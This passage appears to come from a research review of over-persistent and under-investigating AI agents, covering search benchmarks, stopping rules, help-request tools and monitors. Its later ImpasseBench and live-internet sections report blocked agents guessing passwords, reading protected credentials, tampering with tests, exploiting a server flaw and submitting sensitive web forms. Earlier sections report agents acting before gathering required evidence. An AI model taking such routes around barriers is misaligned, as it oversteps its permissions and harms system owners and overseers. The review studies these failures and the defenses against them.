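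Llama and Gemma searched far too often, GPT-OSS-120B searched half as often as it should have, and Mistral never searched. GPT-5.5's call rate was about right, which alone would suggest that it was well calibrated, but it often searched for the wrong entities and so scored no better than it did without search.

The optimizer's curse probably inflates the hindsight scores somewhat, since they take the higher of two imperfect scores for each entity.

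Search also made some good answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B scored at least 0.9 without search on 150 of the 500 entities, and 32% of those answers dropped to a lower score band when it had to search. On the other 350, search moved 44% to a higher band. Some of the drops would have happened anyway, because scoring errors could only move answers in the top band down.

A tool can lower an agent's accuracy even when the tool's output is correct. On difficult arithmetic word problems, Llama3.2-3B used a calculator 97% of the time and got 2% right. When it could use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. Less access helped because the model often failed to use the calculator properly.

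### Long searches

Some questions require many searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) studied six agents on 830 such questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people had marked the ones relevant to each question. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches found no new relevant documents.

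Agents that searched more did not give better answers. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, got 74.1% of the questions right with a median of 14 searches. GPT-OSS-120B, the least accurate, got 38.0% right with a median of 33 searches, the most of any agent. This doesn't show that searching caused wrong answers, because agents keep searching when they can't find what they need. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and in 48–64% of the wrong runs, the agent never found a document that contained the answer.

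Liu and Zhu therefore describe much of this extra searching as rational continuation. As with the 200 contracts, a search can be worth making even if it finds nothing. These agents would have gained more from better queries than from stopping earlier. The evidence of excessive searching is stronger after an agent found its first document with the answer. From then on, 58–74% of searches added nothing new, though the agent may have used some of them to check its answer.

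The researchers estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 would have preserved at least 97%. These estimates assume that an agent would give the same answer if the harness stopped it early, so the true figures may be lower.

Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for research tasks, often searched until it could no longer answer. It ended 38% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because its context window had filled up. Search results made up 85% of the text in the window.

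Agents also search inefficiently when they already have the information to do better. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, and the agents had to work out what the tools did by trial and error over five tasks. In one version, seven of the tools swapped names with one another after each task.

An agent can find a tool that has moved with few extra calls. Suppose it calls the name it remembers for reading files and gets a list of users instead. It should then try the old name of the user-listing tool, see which tool is there now, and continue in the same way until it reaches the file reader. This takes six extra calls in the benchmark. Each task requires four tools, and there is a 71% chance that at least one of them has moved, so the method adds about 4.25 calls per task on average.

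Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 5.6 times as many extra calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 7.4 to 8.9 times as many, depending on its reasoning setting. They tried the next name in the chain on only 11–14% of opportunities, compared with about 11% for random choice. More reasoning made Sonnet's search less repetitive but no more likely to follow the chain. At high reasoning, Gemini still completed 90% of its five-task runs and Sonnet completed all of them, so most of the problem did not show up in their success rates.

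The comparison with 4.25 calls is a little unfair because it assumes the agent identified every tool during the first task. By the end of that task, Gemini and Sonnet had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. Their near-random choice of the next name is better evidence that they weren't using what they had learned.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Agents often investigate too little when a task involves changing something. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Evidence to Action* with 656 simulated cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In a typical case, a user asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent should find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate, and check that it qualifies. An automatic evaluator looks for each of these steps in the record of the agent's actions, so an agent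 that issues the correct refund without checking still fails.

The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. In the 175 cases that called for investigating and then taking no action, agents stopped before completing the required investigation 21.7% to 62.9% of the time, depending on the model and harness. In cases that called for a single action, 37.0% to 66.9% of the agents' attempts came before they had all the required evidence. When they did have it, nine of the ten model-harness combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time, so most of the difficulty was in the investigation.

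The same models usually made the right decision when they didn't have to gather the evidence themselves. When Lin and colleagues described a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it, eight of the ten combinations were right more than 90% of the time. GLM-5.2, running in its developer's harness, scored 97.7% on these questions but 12–34% on the tasks where it had to investigate and act.

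In another experiment, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable in 43 of the cases. The three combinations they tested still acted in about half of the runs. Adding irrelevant records made the agents do about one more lookup per run but had no clear effect on how often they acted. An agent can therefore search more than necessary and still act without the evidence it needs.

These failure rates partly reflect how strict the benchmark is. Lin and colleagues decided which checks each case required and did not show the agents the list, and some companies might consider a few of those checks optional. But skipping a check before a refund can do more harm than an unnecessary lookup, so a strict standard is reasonable for this kind of task.

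### Effort settings

Developers can influence both errors through a model's effort setting, which affects how much it thinks and how many tools it calls. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort the model searches less often and is more likely than the earlier Fable 5 to answer from memory. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected turns, or telling the model that recognizing a name is no reason to skip a search, especially in fast-moving fields.

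Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before a long task is done, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. It may list the remaining work, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort. Anthropic recommends adding an instruction to persist.

Higher settings can waste effort. At high and above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. On Anthropic's coding tests, xhigh used many more tokens than high but raised scores only slightly. Anthropic's advice for Fable 5 included the instruction "When you have enough information to act, act" to address a related problem, excessive planning.

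These guides describe tendencies but not how often they occur. Telling an agent to persist could also make it continue when it is truly blocked. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to retry after errors but to stop if it needs something only the user can provide.

### Which error is more common

Whether agents search too much or stop too soon depends largely on the task. On short factual questions, where a search takes little effort and changes nothing, agents more often search too much, though some models search too rarely. On long research questions, agents make many fruitless searches, but often because they haven't found the answer. When a task requires an action, stopping too soon is the more serious problem, because agents often act or give up before they have checked enough.

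A single model can make both errors. GPT-OSS-120B searched too rarely when Wu and colleagues asked it to describe entities, but searched more than any other agent in Liu and Zhu's study.

Models also differ on the same task. In ScrambleToolBench's scrambled conditions, GPT-5.4 quit early in every run it failed. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of budget in 97.5% of its failed runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all of its own. When the tools changed names, Gemini 3.1 Pro quit early in 18 of 20 runs at low reasoning effort but completed 18 of 20 at high effort. Most of those early exits were therefore premature, since the same model could do the tasks.

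Changing the harness can make one error less common and the other more common. When Lin and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from its developer's harness to a general-purpose one, the share of single-action cases in which it acted too early fell from 66% to 29%. But the share in which it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, so it failed about as often overall.

GPT-5.4 was wrong to stop early in ScrambleToolBench, since other models' results showed that the tasks were solvable. But stopping to report the problem is correct when a task is permanently blocked, like those Chen and colleagues designed.

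## Why agents keep searching after judging the results useless

To leave a broken source at the right time, an agent must judge each result, keep track of its judgments, and act on them. The supplier agent has to recognize that a page about garden irrigation doesn't help, count how many such pages it has seen in a row, and at some point stop using the search tool. An agent that searches too long may have failed at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which. Better reading would help an agent that mistakes irrigation pages for price lists, but not one that recognizes them and searches again anyway.

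Zhang and colleagues tested agents with broken search tools to tell these failures apart. Most of the agents judged the results well but rarely acted on those judgments by stopping.

### What the agents recognized

Each question required facts from two paragraphs in a collection of ten. The agent had eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup in the current paragraph, or a final answer. The researchers knew which two paragraphs mattered and which results they had swapped for irrelevant text, so they could tell whether each result was useful. Besides the permanent failure and the three recovering sources described earlier, every agent also faced a source that always worked and one that worked twice and then failed. An agent can't do well across all six by always quitting at once or by never quitting.

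The seven agents were four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a small open model that its developers had trained to search. To find out how an agent judged a result without affecting its run, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy.

Wherever the researchers recorded judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them didn't call everything useless. When a relevant paragraph first appeared, Qwen2.5-7B called it useful 57% of the time, and three larger open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 77–98% of the time. Search-R1 called all of the failing source's results useless, but it also called 89% of real results useless, so its judgments are little evidence that it can tell bad results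 from good ones.

Five of the seven agents almost never stopped to answer after a run of bad results. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 (just under 7%). In most of the other runs, they searched until the budget ran out. Yet when the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 questions right from memory.

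The open models often judged a result in their own reasoning, and that judgment matched their answer to the side question on the copy 87–96% of the time. The side question therefore didn't create these judgments.

To test whether agents recognized the failures but still expected the next search to succeed, the researchers asked three small models, again on a copy, for the probability of success if the agent continued and if it answered now. Only Qwen3-8B overrated continuing. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favored answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Answering would usually have been the better choice. After five useless results, an immediate answer was right 15–17% of the time, while continuing led to a right answer at most 7% of the time.

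The basic prompt, however, didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Without a stated limit or penalty, an agent has some reason to keep searching. The researchers therefore later varied the information in the prompt, but first they needed a way to measure what the agent's stopping depended on.

### The time-matched contrast

If a source fails from the start, comparing how often an agent answers after five useless results and after two can't separate the effect of the results from the effect of time. A longer run of useless results also means that more time has passed, so an agent that always stops at the sixth action would score well without considering the results.

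Zhang and colleagues remove this confusion by comparing different histories at the same step. Their time-matched contrast, written Δ, is

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

Suppose an agent has just received its fifth result. In history A, all five were useless. In history B, only the third was useful. The table shows how often agents with four different policies would answer.

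| Policy | After two useless results | History A | History B | Long run minus short run | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer after the fifth result, whatever it was | 0% | 100% | 100% | +1 | 0 |
| Answer after five useless results in a row | 0% | 100% | 0% | +1 | +1 |
| Answer only on the last action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Answer sometimes, but only after finding something useful | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 | −0.3 |

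Comparing long runs with short ones gives the first two policies the same score, even though one decides by how long the run has lasted and the other by the evidence. Comparing A with B gives them different scores. The published contrast pools decisions after three, four, five and six results, so a rule that acts only after the fifth result scores about +0.35 instead of +1. The contrast excludes the last permitted action, when any agent has a reason to answer.

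With the basic prompt, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four general-purpose open models. A negative value is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that has found something useful may be right to answer. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of one more "useless" judgment while holding constant whether the agent had found anything useful earlier. For the three smaller models, each additional "useless" judgment had almost no influence on when they stopped, lowering the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

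### What more information changed

The researchers then gave the agents information they might have lacked. The table shows Δ for each prompt version, with the enforced rule in the last row for comparison. The stated budget and stated rule prompts both included permission to answer from memory, and the price per call prompt added a price to the stated budget prompt.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
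| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| Enforced rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

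Allowing the models to answer from memory barely affected the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but in good runs as well as bad ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 1% to 20% when the source never recovered. When the source recovered after three bad results, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions, and its success rate fell from 50% to 37%.

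Stating the budget raised the overall success of all four models, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B, from 19% to 33%. But when the source was failing, the three smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers at the last action the budget allowed.

Writing the rule into the prompt ("if five consecutive results are useless, answer") only partly worked. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it some of the time, while the other two models stopped early regardless of how they had judged the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from almost never answering when the source was failing to answering 57% of the time, but when it stopped depended only weakly on the evidence.

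With a penalty of 0.05 points per call and 1 point for a correct answer, the three smaller models still answered mostly at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted strongly and answered on 98.5% of failing-source questions, but it did so regardless of the evidence. It still succeeded on 66% of questions overall, compared with 61% on the same questions under the enforced rule. Some of that lead came from formatting fixes that the enforced-rule runs lacked. Even so, for this model, stating the penalty in the prompt produced at least as high a success rate as enforcing a rule that tracks the evidence.

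The running count is the most informative of these tests because the agent doesn't have to keep count itself. At every step, the harness added the agent's latest judgment and its current number of consecutive useless results to the conversation, then asked it to continue or answer. Δ stayed negative for all three models tested, which it shouldn't have if the agents had merely lost count. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 19% to 36%, but only because it now stopped early in general. Since these models judged accurately and could see the total, they failed at turning the total into an action. However, the researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance and didn't run it on the larger models.

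Agents might also keep using a bad source because their only alternative is to give up. To test this, the researchers added a backup search tool that was slower and more expensive but always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, typically after a single useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%, and it answered 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

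Reasoning before each action changed behavior more than most prompts did. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered on 97% of failing-source questions, up from 11% with it off. But when the source recovered after two bad results, the model answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions, and its Δ was +0.01. Reasoning made it quicker to answer from memory, which raised its average success, but did not make it better at telling when a source had failed.

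### The enforced rule

In the enforced version, the harness counts the useless judgments and forces an answer after five in a row. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the meaningful results are whether success improves and whether the stopping point still depends on the budget.

Average success across the six conditions rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the four open models and by 9.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains came mainly from failing sources, where success rose from 3% to 27% for Qwen3-32B and from 0% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On sources that recovered or never failed, the researchers tested whether the rule lowered success by no more than five points. The rule passed 18 of 20 tests and narrowly failed the other two, both with Qwen3-8B. The pattern held on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had chosen Δ as the main measure in advance.

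When the stated budget doubled from 8 to 16 actions, the small models still answered at the deadline, while the enforced rule stopped them at the same point as before. The table gives the median action at which each model answered on a permanently failing source, and its average number of calls per question, for each budget.

| Model | Stated budget: action of answer | Stated budget: calls | Enforced rule: action of answer | Enforced rule: calls |
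| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

With the stated budget, Qwen3-8B got 20% of these questions right with 8 actions and 18% with 16. Under the enforced rule, Qwen2.5-7B often gives up after one useless result and answers at its second action, before the rule can apply. Stating the budget makes this less common, so combining it with the rule raised the model's overall success from 24% with the rule alone to 38%.

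The rule doesn't need the agent's own judgment if the failures are obvious. A crude detector that marks a result as useless when it shares few words with the question did about as well. Asking the model to judge every result adds three to five calls per question, but most of these calls can be avoided by using keywords to find judgments the agent has already written in its reasoning. This worked for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, with success within one point of the original rule. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes down a judgment.

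Even with the rule, most answers were wrong when the source failed permanently. The experiment scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing from memory can only raise the score. A purchasing manager, however, would be worse off with an invented price than with none. The experiment supports leaving the source after enough useless results, but in the supplier case the agent should then return the task to the manager instead of guessing.

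### Claude Sonnet 5 and the limits of the experiment

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared sources that had failed from the start with sources that had failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 failing-source questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it, compared with 282 of 284 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule raised Sonnet's success on failing sources from 40% to 51%, but the overall gain of two points could be due to chance, since the researchers ran it on only 100 questions.

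Training a model to search didn't have the same effect. When the source was failing, Search-R1 answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. It was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failed searches.

Most of the tests used small open models. The researchers used stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.1, only to label judgments. Sonnet's partial success suggests that the gap may be smaller in better models, but one model tested on 100 questions is weak evidence for a trend.

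The failures were also artificial, because text from an unrelated question is easy to recognize. Real search tools more often return pages on the right subject that lack the answer. When the researchers simulated this by removing the key facts from relevant pages, the open models called the pages useless 76–97% of the time, and after five such judgments they answered on 5–21% of questions. The gap between judging results useless and stopping was smaller than with unrelated text, but it remained.

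The threshold of five bad results suits sources that recover early. The researchers chose it using practice questions where sources recovered after at most three bad results. When sources recovered only after five, the rule forced an answer just before the source started working, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41% to 20%. A harness needs a threshold that matches how its own tools fail, which the developer may not know in advance.

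### The same gap before the first call

Other researchers have found that models call tools even for tasks they can recognize as needing none. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task required, then separately let them do the task. On 398 tasks that needed no tool, such as translations and summaries, GPT-5.5 correctly recognized this 68% of the time, but in two-thirds of those cases it called a tool anyway. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized it 45% of the time, up from 29% without reasoning, but nearly always called a tool anyway. Reasoning had not made this model less likely to call tools it didn't need. Some of these calls may have been reasonable checks, since a user who supplies a translation tool might expect the agent to use it.

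Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied four small models. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, the models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 27–54% of arithmetic problems and 31–42% of factual questions. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed the tool. In the two models they traced case by case, the probe was right in most of the cases where the model chose wrongly.

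A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the models knew they needed help. In arithmetic, the probe may partly be picking up the length of the sum. Even so, when the researchers made Qwen3-8B call a tool exactly when the probe indicated a need, its wrong choices on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%. Similarly, in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls suppressed necessary ones too, while a probe-based method cut calls by 38% and lost only 1.7% in accuracy.

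Asking models directly whether they needed a tool gave more mixed results. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the models' answers usually matched what they did next but were poor guides to whether they actually needed the tool. For every factual question, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a tool and then didn't search, so its answers always matched what it did, even when it needed to search.

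Details unrelated to the task can also trigger or prevent a call. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave one model a simulated door, a current list showing which key worked, and an optional inspection that could only repeat the list. The model inspected first in 14 of 48 runs, and in three of those it had already named the right key. It never inspected when the conversation began with a short exchange about penguins being birds. The model opened the door in every run, with or without that exchange. This is a small experiment with harmless checks, but it shows that a model may look something up for reasons other than what it could learn.

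### Does searching distort judgment?

Another team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), offers a rival explanation in *From Inertia to Objectivity*. They argue that an agent becomes less objective about search results once it has issued the query itself, which they call inertia bias. Their test uses 245 sets of real search results that three people had all marked as irrelevant. The model must either open one of the pages or search again, and searching again is correct. The same results appear as the output of the model's own search in one version and as outside information in the other.

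Models were much more likely to reject irrelevant results that didn't come from their own search. GPT-4.1 rejected them 59% of the time, against 20% when they came from its own search. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 87% and 66%. Across six models, 92% of the choices that changed between the two versions changed in this direction. GPT-4.1 also opened relevant pages less often when they didn't come from its own search (86% against 98%), so a general drop in opening pages explains a fraction of the effect.

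The researchers then had a separate step judge the results without seeing the agent's history. On 50 research questions, this cut the average number of searches from 9.8 to 7.6.

These results don't establish that agents fail because they misjudge the pages, since the test records only what the model does next. A model that knows the pages are irrelevant and opens one anyway gets the same score as a model that thinks they are relevant. The study's appendix describes agents that keep selecting pages they have already recognized as irrelevant. In the *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* experiments, the judgments were almost always right even though the copied conversations included the agent's own queries.

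The two studies also define persistence differently. Searching again is correct in the inertia test but wrong when a source has permanently failed. An agent could pass the inertia test by rejecting every bad page and rewording its query, yet never stop using a broken search tool. Distorted judgment is a more plausible explanation when bad results look relevant, as they often do on the open web, but it can't explain why an agent judges unrelated results useless five times in a row and then searches the same source again.

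## What over-persistent agents do to the systems around them

An agent that keeps querying a broken search tool mostly wastes its own budget. It can do more damage when it looks for another way to finish. Suppose the supplier agent gives up on web search, tries the purchasing files and then a distributor's public catalog, and finds no current price in either. Its remaining options are to send the quote form in the company's name or to try to get into the distributor's price database, which is for registered dealers only. If the agent ranks its options only by their chance of producing the price, both are sensible next steps.

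An over-persistent agent can end up trying unauthorized routes without any bad intent. Permitted routes are usually the easiest, so the agent tries them first. As those fail, unauthorized routes make up a larger share of the options it has left.

### Twelve ways to block a repair

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, ImpasseBench, to study this pattern. It starts from 102 bug-fixing tasks in ten Python projects. An agent can solve each task until the researchers introduce one of twelve faults. In the table, "sandbox" means the isolated computer on which the agent works.

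| Type of fault | Faults | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent barrier | Read-only disk; full disk; source code the agent can't read; source code it can't change; missing package; sandbox lost early | Try permitted fixes, then report what help is needed |
| Limit on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the repair and say that it is untested |
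| Temporary fault | One failed call to Git, the version-control program; two failed calls to the sandbox | Retry and carry on |
| Mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Check, and report the mismatch |

A program locates the sufficient-evidence point (t\*) by comparing the agent's calls and their results with the criteria for each fault. The criteria generally require a set number of consecutive failures and a sign of the cause. One explicit error is enough to establish that a disk is read-only. A lost sandbox requires three consecutive connection errors, because the temporary version of the fault produces two and then clears.

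Reaching t\* doesn't prove that further work is useless. In a follow-up experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed at least 46 of 100 bugs without outside help even though a package was missing, presumably because it could still edit the code.

Eight models attempted the tasks under every applicable fault, once with a basic set of tools and once with an added tool for asking a human for help. This produced 19,371 trajectories, nearly all in matched pairs. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could stop honestly by declaring the task complete but unverified. However, that label poorly describes a run in which the agent has repaired nothing, and it may have discouraged some agents from stopping.

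### What the agents did once blocked

With the basic tools, agents facing a persistent barrier reached sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs. In pairs where both runs reached it, these agents did so at step 7.5 on average and then made 38.9 more calls. Only 20.3% stopped within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% exhausted the 80-step budget.

After the sandbox had permanently stopped responding, 79% of Kimi K2.5's further calls exactly repeated an earlier one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 6% were exact repeats, and the rest were new requests to the same unresponsive machine.

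Chen and colleagues also looked for unsafe requests, which they defined as guessing passwords, reading protected credentials, and three ways of tampering with existing tests. In the same pairs, 166 runs (3.89%) contained at least one. Password guessing appeared in 110 runs, credential reading in 78 and test tampering in five, with some overlap. In every case, the agent already had enough evidence that it was blocked. The count includes refused requests, and all runs took place in disposable test environments, so these figures measure attempts rather than damage.

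In the run with the read-only Python library, described earlier, the agent tried to guess a password at step 69, tampered with the tests at step 74, and ran out of budget at step 80. It had sufficient evidence to stop much earlier. The paper's introduction puts that point at step 5, but the detailed record in the appendix puts it at step 13, one step after the agent encountered the fault.

The table shows how each model behaved at persistent barriers, first with the basic tools and then with the added tool for asking for help.

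| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence | Runs cut off by a limit | Runs with an unsafe request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10 → 2 | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 → 4 | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 14 | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 → 29 | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 → 23 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 → 36 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% |
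| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22 → 18 | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15 → 14 | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

### Does persistence cause the unsafe requests?

Chen and colleagues conclude that over-persistence drives unsafe workarounds. Their main evidence is that every unsafe request came after the sufficient-evidence point. But an average run has 7.5 steps before that point and 38.9 calls after it, so about 84% of unsafe requests would come after it even if agents made them at random moments.

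But chance can't account for the rest. At that rate, about 27 of the 166 runs should have had an unsafe request in the early period, and none did. Even if all 166 had lasted the full 80 steps, the expected number would be about 16.

For much of the early period, however, the agent hasn't yet run into the barrier, so it has no reason to guess a password. Once it hits the barrier, sufficient evidence can follow almost immediately. In the read-only library run, it came one step later. The timing therefore shows that agents make unsafe requests after something blocks them, but not whether persistence matters beyond that.

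A long run isn't enough by itself to cause unsafe requests. In the runs where the reported bug was already gone, agents often went on too long, but they weren't locked out of anything. By the published rates, about 167 of these 812 runs hit a limit, and none contained an unsafe request. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the limit in 29 of its 98 runs of this kind, and it made unsafe requests only at persistent barriers, in 18% of those runs.

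Comparing models also suggests that persistence alone does not determine how often an agent makes unsafe requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most persistent models and almost never made one. GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself, about 11 calls after it had sufficient evidence, yet 4.1% of its runs contained an unsafe request. Per call made after sufficient evidence, Sol had slightly more unsafe runs than Gemini 3.5 Flash and over 40 times as many as Haiku.

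I tentatively think that a barrier gives an agent something to get around, that models vary greatly in how readily they try to force their way past it, and that persistence mainly gives the willing ones more chances. Whatever the cause, ending each run at the sufficient-evidence point would have prevented every detected unsafe request. It would also have lost some good work, such as the repairs Qwen completed without the missing package.

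### A way to ask for help

The first remedy was the added tool, which ends the run and sends a human a ticket. At persistent barriers, it cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents had sufficient evidence at the same step as before, but then made 17.5 further calls instead of 38.9.

The tool came with an instruction to hand off persistent problems that the agent couldn't fix. Chen and colleagues didn't test the two separately, so the benefit may come from the tool, the instruction, or the implied message that an unfinished task is acceptable. A developer who adds only the tool may see a smaller effect.

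The researchers acknowledge that the drop in unsafe requests also doesn't show that agents made better choices at each step, because shorter runs leave fewer opportunities for unsafe requests. If unsafe runs had fallen in proportion to the number of calls, their share would have dropped to about 1.75%. Shorter runs could therefore explain about two-thirds of the improvement, or more if agents make most unsafe requests late in a run.

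The effect also depended on the fault. When agents couldn't change the source code, the share of runs with an acceptable ending rose from 18% to 73%. When a package was missing, that share didn't improve, and agents asked for help in only two of 264 runs.

The drawback was ten premature handoffs, all in the 816 runs where the sandbox failed twice and then recovered. GPT-5.6 Terra made nine of them and Kimi K2.5 made one, each time giving up without having changed any code. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though a change of that size could be due to chance.

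In all ten runs, the first failed call was to the file editor. Terra handed off in nine of the 15 runs where an editor call failed first, and in none of the 87 where a command failed first. The two models carried on after an editor failure in 14 other runs, eight of which ended in a successful repair. In most of the 14, the model made its changes through the command line and never went back to the editor.

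With the tool, agents made ten premature handoffs in 1,632 runs with temporary faults (0.6%), while budget exhaustion at persistent barriers fell by 26.9 percentage points. At these rates, the tool would cause as many premature handoffs as it prevented exhausted budgets if temporary faults were about 44 times as common as persistent ones, which may be the case in some real systems. The benchmark's temporary faults clear after one or two failures, and longer ones could lead to more premature handoffs.

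The language model GPT-5.6 Terra judged 74.1% of the handoff tickets sufficient for a person to start work. Nearly all of them named the blocker and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and tested. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own tickets the highest ratings. It didn't know which model had written each ticket, but it may still favor its own style, and nobody has compared its ratings with human ones.

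### A monitor for a model that ignores the tool

Qwen3-Coder-30B submitted a ticket in only 19.7% of its runs at persistent barriers. Chen and colleagues therefore gave it a second remedy, a monitor in the harness that detects patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions on the same file. When the monitor finds one, it adds a partly completed ticket and a reminder that lists the evidence and prompts the agent to consider what it can still do. The agent remains free to continue.

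The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers each. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and let the agent resume. With the monitor, handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Most of the gain came from two barriers, as the number of completed repairs out of 102 shows.

| Barrier | Without monitor | With monitor |
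| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code the agent can't change | 2 | 43 |
| Source code the agent can't read | 4 | 26 |
| Full disk | 1 | 9 |
| Read-only disk | 0 | 7 |
| Sandbox lost early | 32 | 26 |

The monitor sends no reminder about a lost sandbox, because connection errors alone aren't enough to tell whether the loss is permanent. Premature handoffs are most likely in these cases, so sending no reminder avoids the ones that came with the first remedy. In later tests with temporary faults, the monitor never prompted a handoff.

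On tasks with no fault, the success rate was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The sample was too small to meet the researchers' own standard for ruling out harm, but the monitor sent no reminders on these tasks, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. The experiment can't show whether a monitor prevents unsafe requests, since this model made none with or without the monitor.

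### Incidents on the live internet

Agents have also worked around restrictions on systems that belong to other people. Besides the data-seeking cases mentioned earlier, Anthropic's October 2026 report describes agents using a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

These cases don't all have the same cause. The table sorts the main examples by what the agent was trying to do. It draws on Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

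| Case | What the agent wanted | What stood in the way | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted government data | Facts for a question or project | A token or a fee | Seeking data |
| Link shorteners | The contents of webpages | A limit on the length of addresses | Seeking data |
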